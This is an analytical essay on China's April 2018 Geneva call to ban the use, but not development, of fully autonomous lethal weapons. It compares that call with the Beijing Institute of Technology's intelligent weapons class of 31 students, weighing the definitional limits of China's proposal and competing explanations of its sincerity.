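# The Beijing Institute of Technology's intelligent weapons class and China's 2018 position on lethal autonomous weapons

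## What China proposed in Geneva in April 2018

In April 2018 China told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that it wanted to ban the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which kill without any human in control. Six months later the Beijing Institute of Technology, a state university with a long record in weapons research, opened a course to train designers of "intelligent" weapons. This is the usual Chinese military term for weapons that use AI to find, track or attack targets. Critics took the two events together as evidence that China's support for a ban was tactical. Whether they were right depends first on what China asked for, in which forum, and about which weapons.

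### The Convention and its expert group

The forum was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular classes of weapons. Most of its substantive rules are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left over from war. A government that wants to cover something new asks for a sixth protocol. The treaty's full name includes the phrase "Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use", and the protocols mostly govern the use of weapons and much less their production. Member states decide by consensus, so in practice a single determined objector can stop a new protocol.

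In 2016 the member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, roughly those that select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Group is open to every interested state, and campaigners may attend and speak. Its mandate, which opens the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), gave it ten days of meetings in 2018 and required it to adopt even its own report by consensus. Eighty-four states attended the first of that year's sessions, on 9–13 April, according to *Report on Activities* (2018) by Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban. The states took no formal decisions that week.

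The delegates also had no agreed definition of the weapons they had come to discuss. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) records disagreement about whether such weapons already existed, whether they had to be lethal, whether the description should include a capacity to learn, and whether it mattered that a system had a "stop button". Delegates also debated whether a weapon with a manual override fell within the Group's remit. Some governments wanted a working definition first, while others thought the talks could go on without one. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) had argued for listing general characteristics and leaving the boundary open, since the technology kept changing. The definition mattered because a state that defines the weapon narrowly enough can support a ban on it while giving up very little.

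### Two papers and a statement

China had set out a position sixteen months earlier, in its *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference*, dated 12 December 2016. It asked states to agree on a definition first, and objected that "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners preferred, was too vague for the purpose. It doubted that autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, and stated that they could not make proportionate decisions, which require weighing expected harm to civilians against military gain. It also expected that it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable for their use. China argued that national legal reviews of new weapons would not solve this, because they vary from country to country and their findings are not binding. It therefore supported "a legally binding protocol on issues related to the use" of these weapons,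 similar to the existing one on blinding lasers.

China's next paper, CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.7, dated 11 April 2018, did not repeat that support. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compared the two texts within days in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). Kania found that on legal questions the new paper only urged "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". The paper also listed five characteristics for recognising a lethal autonomous weapon.

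On Friday 13 April, the day the Group had set aside for policy options, the Chinese delegation announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a new protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. China probably did not reverse its policy on the Wednesday and again on the Friday. Leaving a sentence out of the Wednesday paper did not necessarily withdraw a policy, and two days is a short time for a government to change its mind. The explicit word "ban" was new on the Friday. The 2016 formula, a protocol on "issues related to the use", could have meant restrictions only, although the blinding laser protocol that China named as its model is a prohibition.

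The evidence for the statement is good, though indirect. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, noted that the full proceedings of the meeting are not available. Campaigners at the meeting reported China's words on Twitter during the session, and Kania confirmed the report with other attendees. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) also welcomed China's call in its own address that Friday, speaking to the delegations that had just heard it. The speaker lists in *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), kept by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors such meetings, show that China spoke twice that day, the first time as third speaker.

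The official United Nations summary does not attribute opinions to individual states. It records that some delegations wanted new binding provisions, possibly including prohibitions like those already in the Convention, which would fit China's call but also several others. Its phrase about indiscriminate harm following a "breakaway of human control" is nearly identical to wording that Kania quotes from China's paper, so it probably reflects what the Chinese delegation told the Group during the debate on human control.

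The evidence that China limited its support to a ban on use comes from essentially one source, the Campaign. It reported that day that the delegation had stressed this limit. Campaigners then asked the delegation directly, and Wareham recorded the answer that China supported banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development or production. This is an advocacy group's account of an exchange, and no Chinese document supports it. But the group had an interest in making the commitment look as broad as possible. It had just added China to its list of countries in favour of a ban, which grew from 22 to 26 that week, and it marked the limit with an asterisk that no other country on the list has.

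### Banning use and banning development

The distinction is old in arms control. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, states renounced the use in war of poison gas and bacteriological weapons but did not agree to stop making or keeping them. Many joined on the condition that they could retaliate in kind, and several major powers then held large chemical arsenals for decades, which the Protocol did not prohibit.

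The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons has much the same structure. Its first article bans states from using laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, and from transferring them to anyone. No article bans developing, producing or storing them. A protocol on autonomous weapons with the same terms would go slightly further than the position China described to the campaigners, because it would also ban exports.

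The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, bans its parties from ever developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, retaining, transferring or using chemical weapons. They must also destroy any they have, and international inspectors verify this. A state bound by such a treaty could hardly train people to design the banned weapon. If only use were banned, it could train the designers and build, test and stockpile the weapon, and would break the rule only by using it in battle.

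A ban on use alone gives commanders a clear rule, and the stigma it creates can outlast war plans. But such a ban would be unusually hard to police for autonomous weapons. Kania points out that nobody can readily tell from a weapon's appearance how autonomous it is or how much a human is controlling it. A drone strike may leave the same wreckage whether or not an operator approved it. The same problem makes a development ban difficult, because one airframe and much of the same software can work with or without an operator's approval. A government could cite this in good faith as a reason to regulate only use.

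China's stated reasons do not fit well with a ban on use alone. In the 2016 paper, China wrote that the "development and use" of these weapons would lower the threshold and the cost of war, and so make wars easier to start and more frequent. If development itself has that effect, a rule about use leaves part of the danger in place. Yet in the same paper China asked only for a protocol on use and for caution in use, and for nothing on development. Later in 2018, in the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China* for that year's session of the UN General Assembly, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs praised efforts to avoid "the outdated path of 'development first, disarmament later'". The chapter on arms control does not mention autonomous weapons, so the ministry was not making a promise about them, but a ban that permits development and forbids only use is hard to reconcile with that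 principle.

The April 2018 paper includes a reason for not going further. In a passage that Kania quotes, China objected to any "pre-set premises or prejudged outcome" that could hold back work on AI. Russia (2018) similarly asked that a definition not undermine research in peaceful robotics and AI, and the principles in the United Nations report include one against hampering peaceful uses of autonomous technology. Both of those texts use the word "peaceful", which does not appear in the Chinese sentence as quoted.

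### The five characteristics

China's proposal to ban use applied to fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the paper of 11 April is the best guide to what China meant by them. The five characteristics, as Kania reproduces them, are:

1. Lethality.
2. Autonomy, meaning the "absence of human intervention and control" throughout the task.
3. Impossibility of termination: "once started there is no way to terminate the device".
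4. Indiscriminate effect: the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. Evolution: the device learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

How many weapons the list covers depends heavily on whether a weapon must have all five characteristics. One cannot be enough, since lethality is on the list and every rifle is lethal. Kania took the list as cumulative, so that a fail-safe for shutting the weapon down, or even limited human involvement combined with an ability to distinguish targets, would put a system outside it. China's 2022 working paper (United Nations, 2022) supports this reading. In it, China repeats the list with small changes and then suggests the blinding laser model for systems "with all of the five characteristics". China may have firmed up its view in the intervening four years, but the cumulative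 reading is still the most natural one for the 2018 list, and the following test assumes it.

For comparison, the last row uses the American military's definition, which Kania quotes from a Pentagon directive: a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. The directive explicitly includes weapons that a human supervises and can override.

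| | Loitering munition with an abort link | Recallable drone swarm that picks targets by type | Weapon that discriminates but has no recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control throughout | No | Arguable | Yes |
| No means of termination | No | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate | No | No | No |
| Evolves by itself | No | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Within China's proposed ban | No | No | No |
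| Autonomous by the US definition | Yes, if it picks its own target | Yes | Yes |

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. If an operator can call off the dive, the munition lacks the second and third characteristics. But if an enemy jams the abort link, nobody can stop the munition, and the five phrases don't specify whether to judge a weapon by its design or by its condition when it is used.

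Suppose next that a swarm of drones searches for air-defence radars, chooses which to attack, attacks without human approval, and returns on command. Whether a recall order that nobody sends amounts to human control is debatable, but the swarm falls outside China's definition either way, because it can be stopped and does not attack regardless of target. Kania reported that on the day of the Geneva statement, the Chinese air force released details of a competition to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms. The air force could evidently call a swarm "fully autonomous" even if it did not meet the diplomats' definition.

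The third case is the most awkward for the definition. Delegates that week discussed a similar weapon, an underwater vessel then under development, with sonar, torpedoes and a ship registry on board, which would hold its fire when it detected a civilian ship. If such a vessel had no link to the shore, it would be lethal, no human would control it, and no one could call it back. But because it would attack only warships, it would lack the fourth characteristic and escape the ban, even though many people would readily call it a killer robot.

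That fourth characteristic weakens the proposal most. The law of war already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so a protocol that covered only indiscriminate weapons would largely repeat an existing ban. Kania adds that no military seems to want a weapon it can never switch off. The Chinese military's official 2011 dictionary defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A weapon that meets this definition can distinguish its targets, and that alone excludes it from the April 2018 paper's definition of a fully autonomous lethal weapon.

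*China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online post, excerpts an article by researchers who interviewed Chinese delegates to the Group. The researchers found that the delegates did not regard the definition as narrow, because they expected rapid technical progress to change which weapons were possible. On that view, the list describes a future danger, which a ban would come in time to prevent, much as states outlawed blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. The position is coherent, but the ban would not cover any weapon in the table.

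### Where the other powers stood

Even this limited proposal went further than the other leading military powers would accept. Wareham recorded that during the week France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States openly opposed talks on a new treaty or protocol for fully autonomous weapons, and that about two dozen other states, mostly European, saw no need for one at the time.

The American delegation submitted a working paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomous weapons technology, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). Russia held that existing systems with a high degree of autonomy should not count as lethal autonomous weapons. This would protect its current arsenal, much as China's five characteristics protected China's. In 2017, France and Germany had proposed a political declaration that would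 affirm that humans make the final decision on lethal force but would not be legally binding.

Austria and others wanted the member states to agree in November on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told the meeting that a protocol could be ready by the end of 2019. China was by far the strongest military power on the campaigners' list of 26 states, and the only permanent member of the UN Security Council on it. However, under the consensus rule a single state could block negotiations, and at least five refused them that week.

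## The intelligent weapons class at the Beijing Institute of Technology

China's proposal in Geneva would have let every state develop autonomous weapons, and so train the people who design them. The Beijing Institute of Technology had trained weapon designers for decades before one of its classes received news coverage in November 2018.

### A weapons university

The Communist Party founded the Beijing Institute of Technology in 1940 at Yan'an, its wartime base, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology now runs it, according to the university's *普通高等学校本科专业设置申请表* (2019), an application to open a new degree. The university's work on weapons also dates from 1940. China Daily's *Weapon Science and Technology* (2023), a profile of the discipline, describes it as the earliest in China to support the equipping of the People's Liberation Army, with subjects ranging from explosives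 to systems for destroying targets. Much of the teaching takes place in the School of Mechatronical Engineering, which has 219 full-time teachers and "a strong focus on the military industry", according to China Daily's *School of Mechatronical Engineering* (2023). The share of weapons graduates who took jobs in defence rose from 64% in 2010 to 85% in 2018, according to the university's *2022年高等教育（本科）国家级教学成果奖申报书* (2022), an application for a national teaching prize.

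The new class was a small addition to all this, and the university had probably begun to plan it before China spoke in Geneva. In 2017 it set up a "special zone" for weapons science, with its own admissions quota and the power to select students. Students in the zone would have one mentor inside the university and one outside, and could follow a single track from bachelor's to postgraduate study. The Beijing Institute of Technology's *新工科研究与实践项目结题报告* (2020), the final report of a project to reform weapons education, describes these arrangements and lists an experimental undergraduate class among the project's results. The prize application dates the project to 15 March 2018, less than a month before the Geneva session.

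### Thirty-one students

On 28 October 2018 the university launched a four-year "experimental programme for intelligent weapons systems" at the headquarters of Norinco, one of China's biggest defence contractors. Stephen Chen broke the story abroad on 8 November in the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper. He reported in *China’s brightest children are being recruited to develop AI ‘killer bots’* that the university had picked 27 men and four women, straight from high school, out of more than 5,000 candidates. The university admitted only 3,686 undergraduates that year, so many of the candidates must never have enrolled there.

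Matriano (2018) reports in *China recruits 31 ‘patriotic’ teens for training in AI weapons program* that each student has two weapons scientists as mentors, a professor and someone from the defence industry. After a short programme of coursework in the first semester, the students choose a field such as mechanical engineering, electronics or overall weapons design. The university then assigns them to a defence laboratory in that field, where they learn by doing. It expects them to go on to a doctorate after the four-year course.

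A professor who helped screen the candidates described the selection criteria to Chen on condition of anonymity. Besides intelligence, the professor said, the university wanted "creative thinking, willingness to fight, a persistence when facing challenges", and it required patriotism and a passion for developing new weapons. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but the account fits the university's own 2022 prize application. There the university gives the motto of its weapons staff as patriotism, dedication, striving and innovation, and says defence specialists should be ready to take risks and work in obscurity. "Willingness to fight" may just be a literal translation of a Chinese word for striving.

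### How the story changed as it spread

Chen cited the university's website for the number of candidates and for an interview with a student who had "loitered at the railway station" in Beijing before giving in to the university's attraction. An official university statement quoted another student: "We are walking a new path, doing things that nobody has done before". *China is recruiting its brightest high schoolers to build AI bots*, a reprint of a later version of Chen's article, reported that the university expected its graduates to become the next leaders of China's AI weapons programme.

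The phrase "killer bots" was the newspaper's, and it appears in the headline but in none of the remarks that Chen and the reprints attribute to the university. The picture above the article came from *Slaughterbots*, an arms-control campaign video. Chen also added the anonymous professor, the comparison with an arms race against the United States, and criticism from Eleonore Pauwels of the United Nations University. China's foreign ministry told the newspaper that it was aware of the possible consequences of lethal autonomous weapons and was promoting work on preventive measures. According to Matriano's summary, the reply did not address the class.

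Other outlets relied on Chen, and some were careless. Chen had written that the students were "all aged 18 and under". The Centre for China Analysis and Strategy, an Indian think tank, copied the phrase correctly into its digest, but The Register's *Chinese teen braniacs are being trained to build new AI weapons* described the students as "all under 18 years old". This made every student a minor, whereas Chen's wording could describe a normal first-year class, since eighteen is an ordinary age to start university. Chen's own headline, which used the word "children", had already suggested that they were minors.

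### What counts as an intelligent weapon

The "killer bots" headline also narrowed the meaning of the programme's title. Kania observed that Chinese military writers speak of "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" more often than of "autonomous weapons". They seem to be referring to how cleverly a weapon finds and attacks its target, regardless of whether a human is in control. Some grade systems by "levels of intelligence", which would make little sense if the term applied only to weapons with no human in control.

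The Chinese military's 2011 dictionary defines an AI weapon less clearly. The word "automatically" in its definition might suggest a weapon that acts without people, but the entry lists "decision assistance systems" among the usual components, along with systems for collecting and managing information, knowledge bases, and systems that carry out the mission. Decision assistance implies that a person makes the decision, so the definition could include a weapon whose software finds and identifies a target and whose operator approves the attack.

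The best example in Kania's study comes from a missile designer at the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned arms maker. The designer expected future cruise missiles to have a very high level of AI and autonomy, and to let commanders steer them in real time, fire and forget them, or give them extra tasks in flight. Such a missile would be intelligent in all three modes, although in the first a human controls it throughout. In 2016 a team at the same company held a contest to classify radar targets using AI. An engineer could spend a career on that problem, and call the results intelligent weapons, while still leaving the launch decision to an officer.

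Almost no weapon that a designer of intelligent weapons would want to build has all five characteristics in China's April 2018 paper. But the broad term "intelligent weapons" includes weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, so the programme's title does not exclude them. The fields open to the students, such as mechanical engineering and electronics, could apply equally to a better fuze or a drone that needs no pilot.

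### What became of the class

The university's later documents mention an experimental class that began in 2018. It is called the "intelligent unmanned systems experimental class" in the 2019 degree application and the "intelligent electromechanical systems experimental class" in the 2020 report on weapons education, where its stated purpose is to provide "a talent reserve" for national defence and for joint military and civilian industry. In both documents the university credits the class with preparing the way for the same new degree, so the two names almost certainly refer to one class. It is probably also the class in Chen's article, because the university, the year, the hand-picked students, the paired mentors and the track towards a doctorate all match, though the university does not explicitly say so.

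If so, two of the first 31 students can be traced to graduation. The Beijing Institute of Technology's *2022年北京高校优秀本科毕业设计（论文）名单* (2022), its section of a list of the city's best undergraduate theses, includes two by students in the electromechanical class who would have started in 2018. One student designed a miniature insect-like robot and its movement controls, and apparently won a national prize for young innovators that August. The other studied how a jet from a riot-control water cannon affects the human head and brain. The university's *2023年北京高校优秀本科毕业设计（论文）名单* (2023) includes two more theses from the class, one on a blast-resistant structure for civil aircraft and one on a robot locust that jumps and glides. These students probably belonged to a second intake, in 2019, which suggests that the class ran more than once.

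None of the four is a thesis on an autonomous weapon. A robot insect might one day carry a camera or an explosive charge, but civilian laboratories build them too. The selection is also skewed, since a university is unlikely to enter secret work for a public prize. The Beijing Institute of Technology's *部分新闻媒体报道* (2022), a collection of press items, lists notices from the weapons special zone about a class numbered 02921801, which may be the intelligent weapons class. That class attended a lecture on research placements and presented proposals for innovation projects.

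The later careers of the other 29 students are unknown. The university reports that 90% of its 2022 graduates in weapons subjects continued to postgraduate study. If the class at least matched that rate, most of its members did too. A student who began a doctorate in 2022 would be finishing it around now, at the end of 2026, and would have had little time to lead a weapons programme.

There is no public evidence that any weapon has come from the class. This is weak evidence either way, because the students were to train in defence laboratories, which do not usually publish who designed what. Other projects show that students at the university do design weapons. The 2022 prize application lists an October 2018 project for a five-kilogram weapon station, light enough for a drone to carry. It also lists prizes from a 2021 China Ordnance Society competition for a vehicle that launches and recovers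 a swarm of fixed-wing drones, and for an underwater munition modelled on an animal. These were student projects, and there is no sign that any army adopted them. The university does not connect them with the experimental class. As of April 2020, Kania had found no direct evidence that the Chinese military had fielded a weapon that fully met the definition in its own dictionary.

### The degree that followed

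The class led to a permanent degree program. In July 2019 the university applied to teach a four-year degree in "intelligent unmanned systems technology", and it won approval. It defined such a system as one that can move over a wide area, carries a payload for a particular task, and is controlled with the support of AI and large amounts of data. The system should be able to complete a mission autonomously in a complex environment, in place of people. The uses named in the application are mostly civilian, such as geological surveys, gathering information at disaster sites, and work in harsh conditions.

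Yet the university classified the degree under weapons in the official list of subjects, and its recruitment forecast explains why. It expected 28 of the first 30 graduates to join five state-owned groups in armaments, aviation, space, electronics and shipbuilding, including ten at Norinco's group, and the other two to join private companies. It expected none to continue studying, so the degree was meant to supply working engineers, while the experimental class was meant to produce leaders and people with doctorates.

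The courses would apply about equally well to a delivery drone or a missile. Students first take circuits, mechanics, signal processing and control theory, then AI, data mining and the cooperative control of many machines, which is the basis of a swarm. Electives include guidance, flight mechanics and target recognition. The university planned to admit 30 students in 2020 and more in later years, and it drew the teachers from its existing degree programs in weapon systems, mechatronics, and detection and guidance.

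By the 2025 intake, the degree had a separate branch for vehicles. The Beijing Institute of Technology's *2025级智能无人系统技术专业培养方案* (2026), the curriculum for the main degree, describes AI as the core technology and says graduates should be able to design, build and test unmanned systems for land, sea, air and space. The vehicle curriculum, the Beijing Institute of Technology's *2025级智能无人系统技术（车辆方向）专业培养方案* (2026), starts from the needs of "national security and economic development".

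The class's stated aims have included law and ethics from the beginning. In its 2019 application, the university predicted that unmanned systems would cause new legal, ethical and moral problems, and called for research on how to regulate and control them. It also required graduates to recognise such problems and understand their own responsibility. But the application's semester-by-semester plan lists no course with a title about the law of war or the ethics of weapons. The closest are a general first-year course on morals and the basics of law, and an optional course on intellectual property. Lecturers may raise the subject in other courses.

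The older degree in weapon systems has a similar aim. Under the Beijing Institute of Technology's *2025级武器系统与工程专业培养方案* (2026), graduates should be able to understand weapons projects from legal, ethical, environmental, safety, economic and social angles about five years into their careers. Engineering accreditation requires much the same of people who design bridges, so the aim does not show that weapons students learn when an attack would be unlawful.

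## Does the contrast show that China was insincere?

On 17 April 2018, four days after the ban call and six months before the class at the Beijing Institute of Technology opened, Kania compared China's statements in Geneva with its air force's contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, which was also meant to explore new concepts for swarm combat. Kania concluded that China's "apparent diplomatic commitment" was unlikely to stop it from building such weapons. This is a forecast of what China would do rather than an accusation of bad faith.

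### Who connected the class with the ban call

When the class made the news in November, few writers connected it with the Geneva talks. The full text of Chen's article, as reprinted in *China is recruiting its brightest high schoolers to build AI bots*, ends with two passages from China's April paper. In the first, China warns that developing and using autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start. In the second, it objects to anything that might impede AI. The warning seems at odds with the class, but Chen did not point this out or mention China's call for a ban.

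Business Insider's *China is said to be recruiting an elite group of 'patriotic' kids* covered the class, the drone-swarm contest and China's April proposal together, again without suggesting that they conflicted. Peter Apps's Reuters column *Are China, Russia winning the AI arms race?* (2019) treated the class as a sign of an arms race and left out China's diplomacy. *China recruits teenagers to build AI weapons*, a news story from that autumn copied on the blog inewsamerica, made the link most plainly, calling it ironic that China had been "the first superpower to endorse" a ban.

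Kania came closer to calling China insincere in the 2020 study of Chinese AI weapons. A note in the study cites the class as an example of university work on unmanned and autonomous weapons. A few lines later, Kania wrote that China's diplomatic proclamations had "contradicted its apparent intentions or activities", and gave the April 2018 call for a ban as an example. But that argument rests on China's narrow definition of lethal autonomous weapons, not on the class.

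The experts Chen interviewed objected to the class on other grounds. Eleonore Pauwels of the United Nations University knew of no earlier university programme to teach young people to design and use AI for military purposes. She said American programmes were more secretive and employed established scientists. She also imagined graduates combining AI with biology to make robot swarms that poison food supplies or weapons that target particular populations. The specialities Chen listed, such as mechanical engineering and electronics, do not include biology. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the class "a very bad idea", saying that machines should never decide to kill humans.

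In its reply to Chen, which did not mention the class, China's foreign ministry also said the country was developing AI for economic, social and scientific progress.

### The argument for insincerity

None of these writers set out the full argument. It would run roughly as follows:

1. China called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons.
2. A Chinese state university then began to train designers of intelligent weapons.
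3. Intelligent weapons are among the weapons that China proposed to ban.
4. A state that really wants to ban a weapon does not prepare to build it.

If all four claims are true, and the university was acting for the state, China did not really want the ban. There is good evidence that China called for the ban, but the other three claims are more doubtful.

### A university course and the intentions of a state

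At least part of the Chinese state evidently wanted more people who could design weapons that use AI. A government ministry runs the university, Norinco hosted the launch of the class, and the students were to work in defence laboratories.

The class reveals much less about the officials who called for the ban. The university had probably begun planning it before the Geneva meeting, and there is no public sign that the foreign ministry or the military high command had a say in it. Opinion differed even within the ministry that runs the university. In September 2018, a month before the class opened, a research academy under the same ministry called on the government to avoid AI arms races, according to *State of AI*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX (Slijper, Beck and Kayser, 2019).

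The class isn't needed to show that China intended to build such weapons. Kania reports that in late 2017 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". An instruction from the country's leader is far better evidence of policy than a course for 31 students, and so is the drone-swarm contest, because a branch of the armed forces ran it and was looking for full autonomy. The air force announced a second drone challenge in November 2019.

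Universities in other countries do comparable work. Slijper and colleagues describe a US Army task force on AI at Carnegie Mellon University, part of a five-year effort costing $72 million. Carnegie Mellon, Cornell and Michigan Technological University also worked on a Pentagon programme for swarms of 250 or more drones and ground robots. In August 2018, the first university graduates arrived at Era, a new Russian town for military research, to study military robotics and AI. Pauwels may still have been right that no other university had a course like the Beijing Institute of Technology's for undergraduates.

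### Whether the students would build the banned weapon

The Chinese term for "intelligent weapons" includes weapons that a human controls. Futurism, a technology news site, described the aim of the class more narrowly, as weapons "that can decide for themselves when to take a human life", which would mean the students were learning to build what China wanted to ban. Apps reported that Chinese researchers expected to have large unmanned submarines at sea by the early 2020s, and that human commanders would still make any decision to attack for the time being. Such a submarine would be an intelligent weapon but would not violate a ban on fully autonomous ones.

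How far the class conflicts with China's call for a ban therefore depends on the definition of the banned weapon. Under China's five characteristics, the students would hardly ever design one, so there is no contradiction. But China would then give up almost nothing by accepting the ban. Jinghan Zeng, a professor at Lancaster University, told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that no known weapon meets the definition, "so what are we going to ban?" (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2023). In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako called China's stance a "comfortable one with little risk".

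A ban with a broad definition, such as the Pentagon's, would require armies to give up any swarm that picks its own targets. China's conduct would then look much worse. Its air force would have been advertising a contest for a banned type of weapon on the day China called for a ban, and some of the students would probably go on to work on other banned weapons.

These complaints conflict, because if the definition excludes everything that China is building, then China is not building what it asked to ban. A critic could still say that China took credit for a broad ban while offering a narrow one, and this charge has some merit. Campaigners reported the words "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems" from the Friday session, and many listeners would assume that these included a swarm that kills without human approval. However, China had set out its definition in an official paper dated two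 days earlier, so delegations did not have to guess what it meant.

The diplomats may also have believed in their definition. The Chinese delegates interviewed in *China’s position on autonomous weapons* expected weapons without human oversight to be developed, especially in technologically advanced countries like the United States. If they were sincere, they were trying to ban something they feared an adversary would build.

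### Preparing to build what one wants to ban

States often keep or build weapons they would like to see banned, as several major powers did with poison gas under the Geneva Protocol.

Outsiders cannot tell from the class whether China was sincere, because a state could call for a ban and train weapon designers with either of two motives. A state that most wants nobody to have the weapon, but fears above all that only its rival will have it, will call for a ban and train designers until a treaty binds the rival. A state that most wants to be the only one with the weapon will also train designers, and may call for a ban in the hope of slowing its rival down. In 2018 no treaty bound any of China's rivals, and the United States and Russia had just refused to negotiate one.

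Defensive research, another possible justification, does not fit the class well. An engineer who has to stop a drone swarm does need to know how it finds its targets, but the professor who spoke to Chen wanted students with "a passion for developing new weapons", and one of the specialities on offer was overall weapon design.

China's best defense is that it never offered to stop developing these weapons. In April it told the campaigners that the ban should cover only use, and in October a state university did what China had said should remain legal. Slijper and colleagues wrote that this distinction between use and development "has raised questions" about China's exact position. It does raise questions, but China did not break its word, because it had openly reserved the right to development.

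The class gives more reason to doubt how much China cared whether a ban would last. Each new group of specialists adds to the number of people, laboratories and companies with an interest in the weapon, which makes a ban harder to agree on and to keep. A government worried about this could at least have published limits for its own forces. As of 2020, Kania knew of no Chinese counterpart to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and Zeng told the AI in Weapons Systems Committee in 2023 that there was still no public Chinese rule on them. Secrecy is normal for the Chinese military, so the lack of public limits doesn't prove bad faith, but it is stronger evidence against China than the class is.

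### Deception, ambiguity, hedging or poor coordination

The case for deception starts with how little China risked by calling for a ban. At least five states had refused to negotiate and the Convention works by consensus, so Chinese diplomats could be fairly sure that no treaty would follow. If one did, the definition would protect China's own programmes. There was also a recent precedent in cyber security. Kania noted that China kept denouncing American "cyber hegemonism" while developing its own offensive cyber capabilities, and that its reported rejection of a UN expert group's final report in 2017 contributed to the collapse of those talks.

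China hid rather little, though, and deception normally involves hiding something. It published its definition and told the campaigners that the ban would not cover development. The air force publicised its contest, and the university described the class on its website.

Kania suggested in 2018 that China may have been strategically ambiguous, keeping its position vague on purpose so that it could side with supporters of a ban and still develop the weapons it wanted. Kania connected this with legal warfare, a Chinese military concept of using law to constrain or discredit an adversary, with aims that include seizing "legal principle superiority" and "restriction through law". Calling for a ban could put pressure on the United States and other democracies, which are more sensitive to public opinion on such weapons, while having little effect inside China.

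That kind of pressure can work. In 2018, after its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone video. China had no visible part in this, but in March 2026 it criticised the Pentagon directly, after reports that American technology companies were under pressure to allow unrestricted military use of their AI. A spokesperson for China's defence ministry insisted that all weapons that use AI must stay under human control, according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026) reported that the ministry also warned of a "Terminator"-like future.

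Legal warfare is a weak explanation because it fits almost any legal position China might take. A sincere proposal would embarrass Washington just as much as an insincere one. Kania points out in a note that Chinese military writers regard the United States as a leading practitioner of legal warfare. They may therefore see their own use of it as self-defence.

China may simply have been hedging, willing to accept a ban that also bound its rivals while preparing for the likelier case that there would be none. Its fear of falling behind seems real, since a 2019 defence white paper quoted by Kania warned of "technology surprise" and a growing "technological generation gap". A country that is behind has good reason to want rules that restrain the leader. The analyst Megha Pardhi, quoted in Slashdot's *China's New AI Policy Doesn't Prevent It From Building Autonomous Weapons*, gave a similar explanation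 for a later Chinese paper on military AI. Pardhi thought Beijing was probably talking about regulation because it feared it could not catch up, or lacked confidence in its own capabilities.

China has also accepted limits on its weapons before. Kania cites research by the political scientist Iain Johnston showing that since Mao's time China has in some cases made "self-constraining commitments to arms control and disarmament treaties". These cases are too few to predict this one, but they do rule out the assumption that China never means what it says about arms control.

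The Communist Party has its own reasons to dislike a weapon that nobody can stop. It prizes central control over the armed forces, and Kania thought the military was unlikely to unleash fully autonomous "killer robots". To illustrate the Party's worries, Kania recalled a Chinese chatbot that went offline after answering "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. China might therefore sincerely support a ban on weapons without an off switch while giving up little.

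Poor coordination would explain the contrast without any plan. In another note to the 2020 study, Kania acknowledged that the foreign ministry might have lacked a clear or agreed position, since the military had sometimes marginalised it on these issues. Zeng told the AI in Weapons Systems Committee that China is "not a unitary actor", and saw a slight tension between diplomats who want to shape international norms and a military that wants less regulation. *Weaponised artificial intelligence and Chinese practices of human–machine interaction*, a 2023 journal article, likewise traces China's ambivalence to competing practices in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy.

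This would account for the timing of events in April 2018, when the written paper left out the ban that the delegation called for two days later, and the air force publicised its swarm contest on the same day as that call. A government planning a deception would probably have avoided that coincidence. But Zeng could not say whether the diplomats or their opponents had more influence. If their opponents did, the diplomats could have been sincere and their call still worth very little.

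China could have opened the class under any of these explanations, so the class does not help to choose between them. The rest of the evidence fits hedging best, because China's 2018 text is vague enough to keep its options open. Poor coordination may explain the timing. Deception remains possible, but no public document supports that claim about China's motives.

### The states that refused a ban

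A state that never offered to ban a weapon can't be accused of hypocrisy for developing it. In that sense the United States and Russia were more candid than China. Slijper and colleagues quote the American delegation as saying in April 2018 that it was "premature" to negotiate any legal or political instrument in 2019, and that autonomy could help armies comply with the law of war. That November, Russia tried to cut the 2019 talks from ten days to five, and the states settled on seven.

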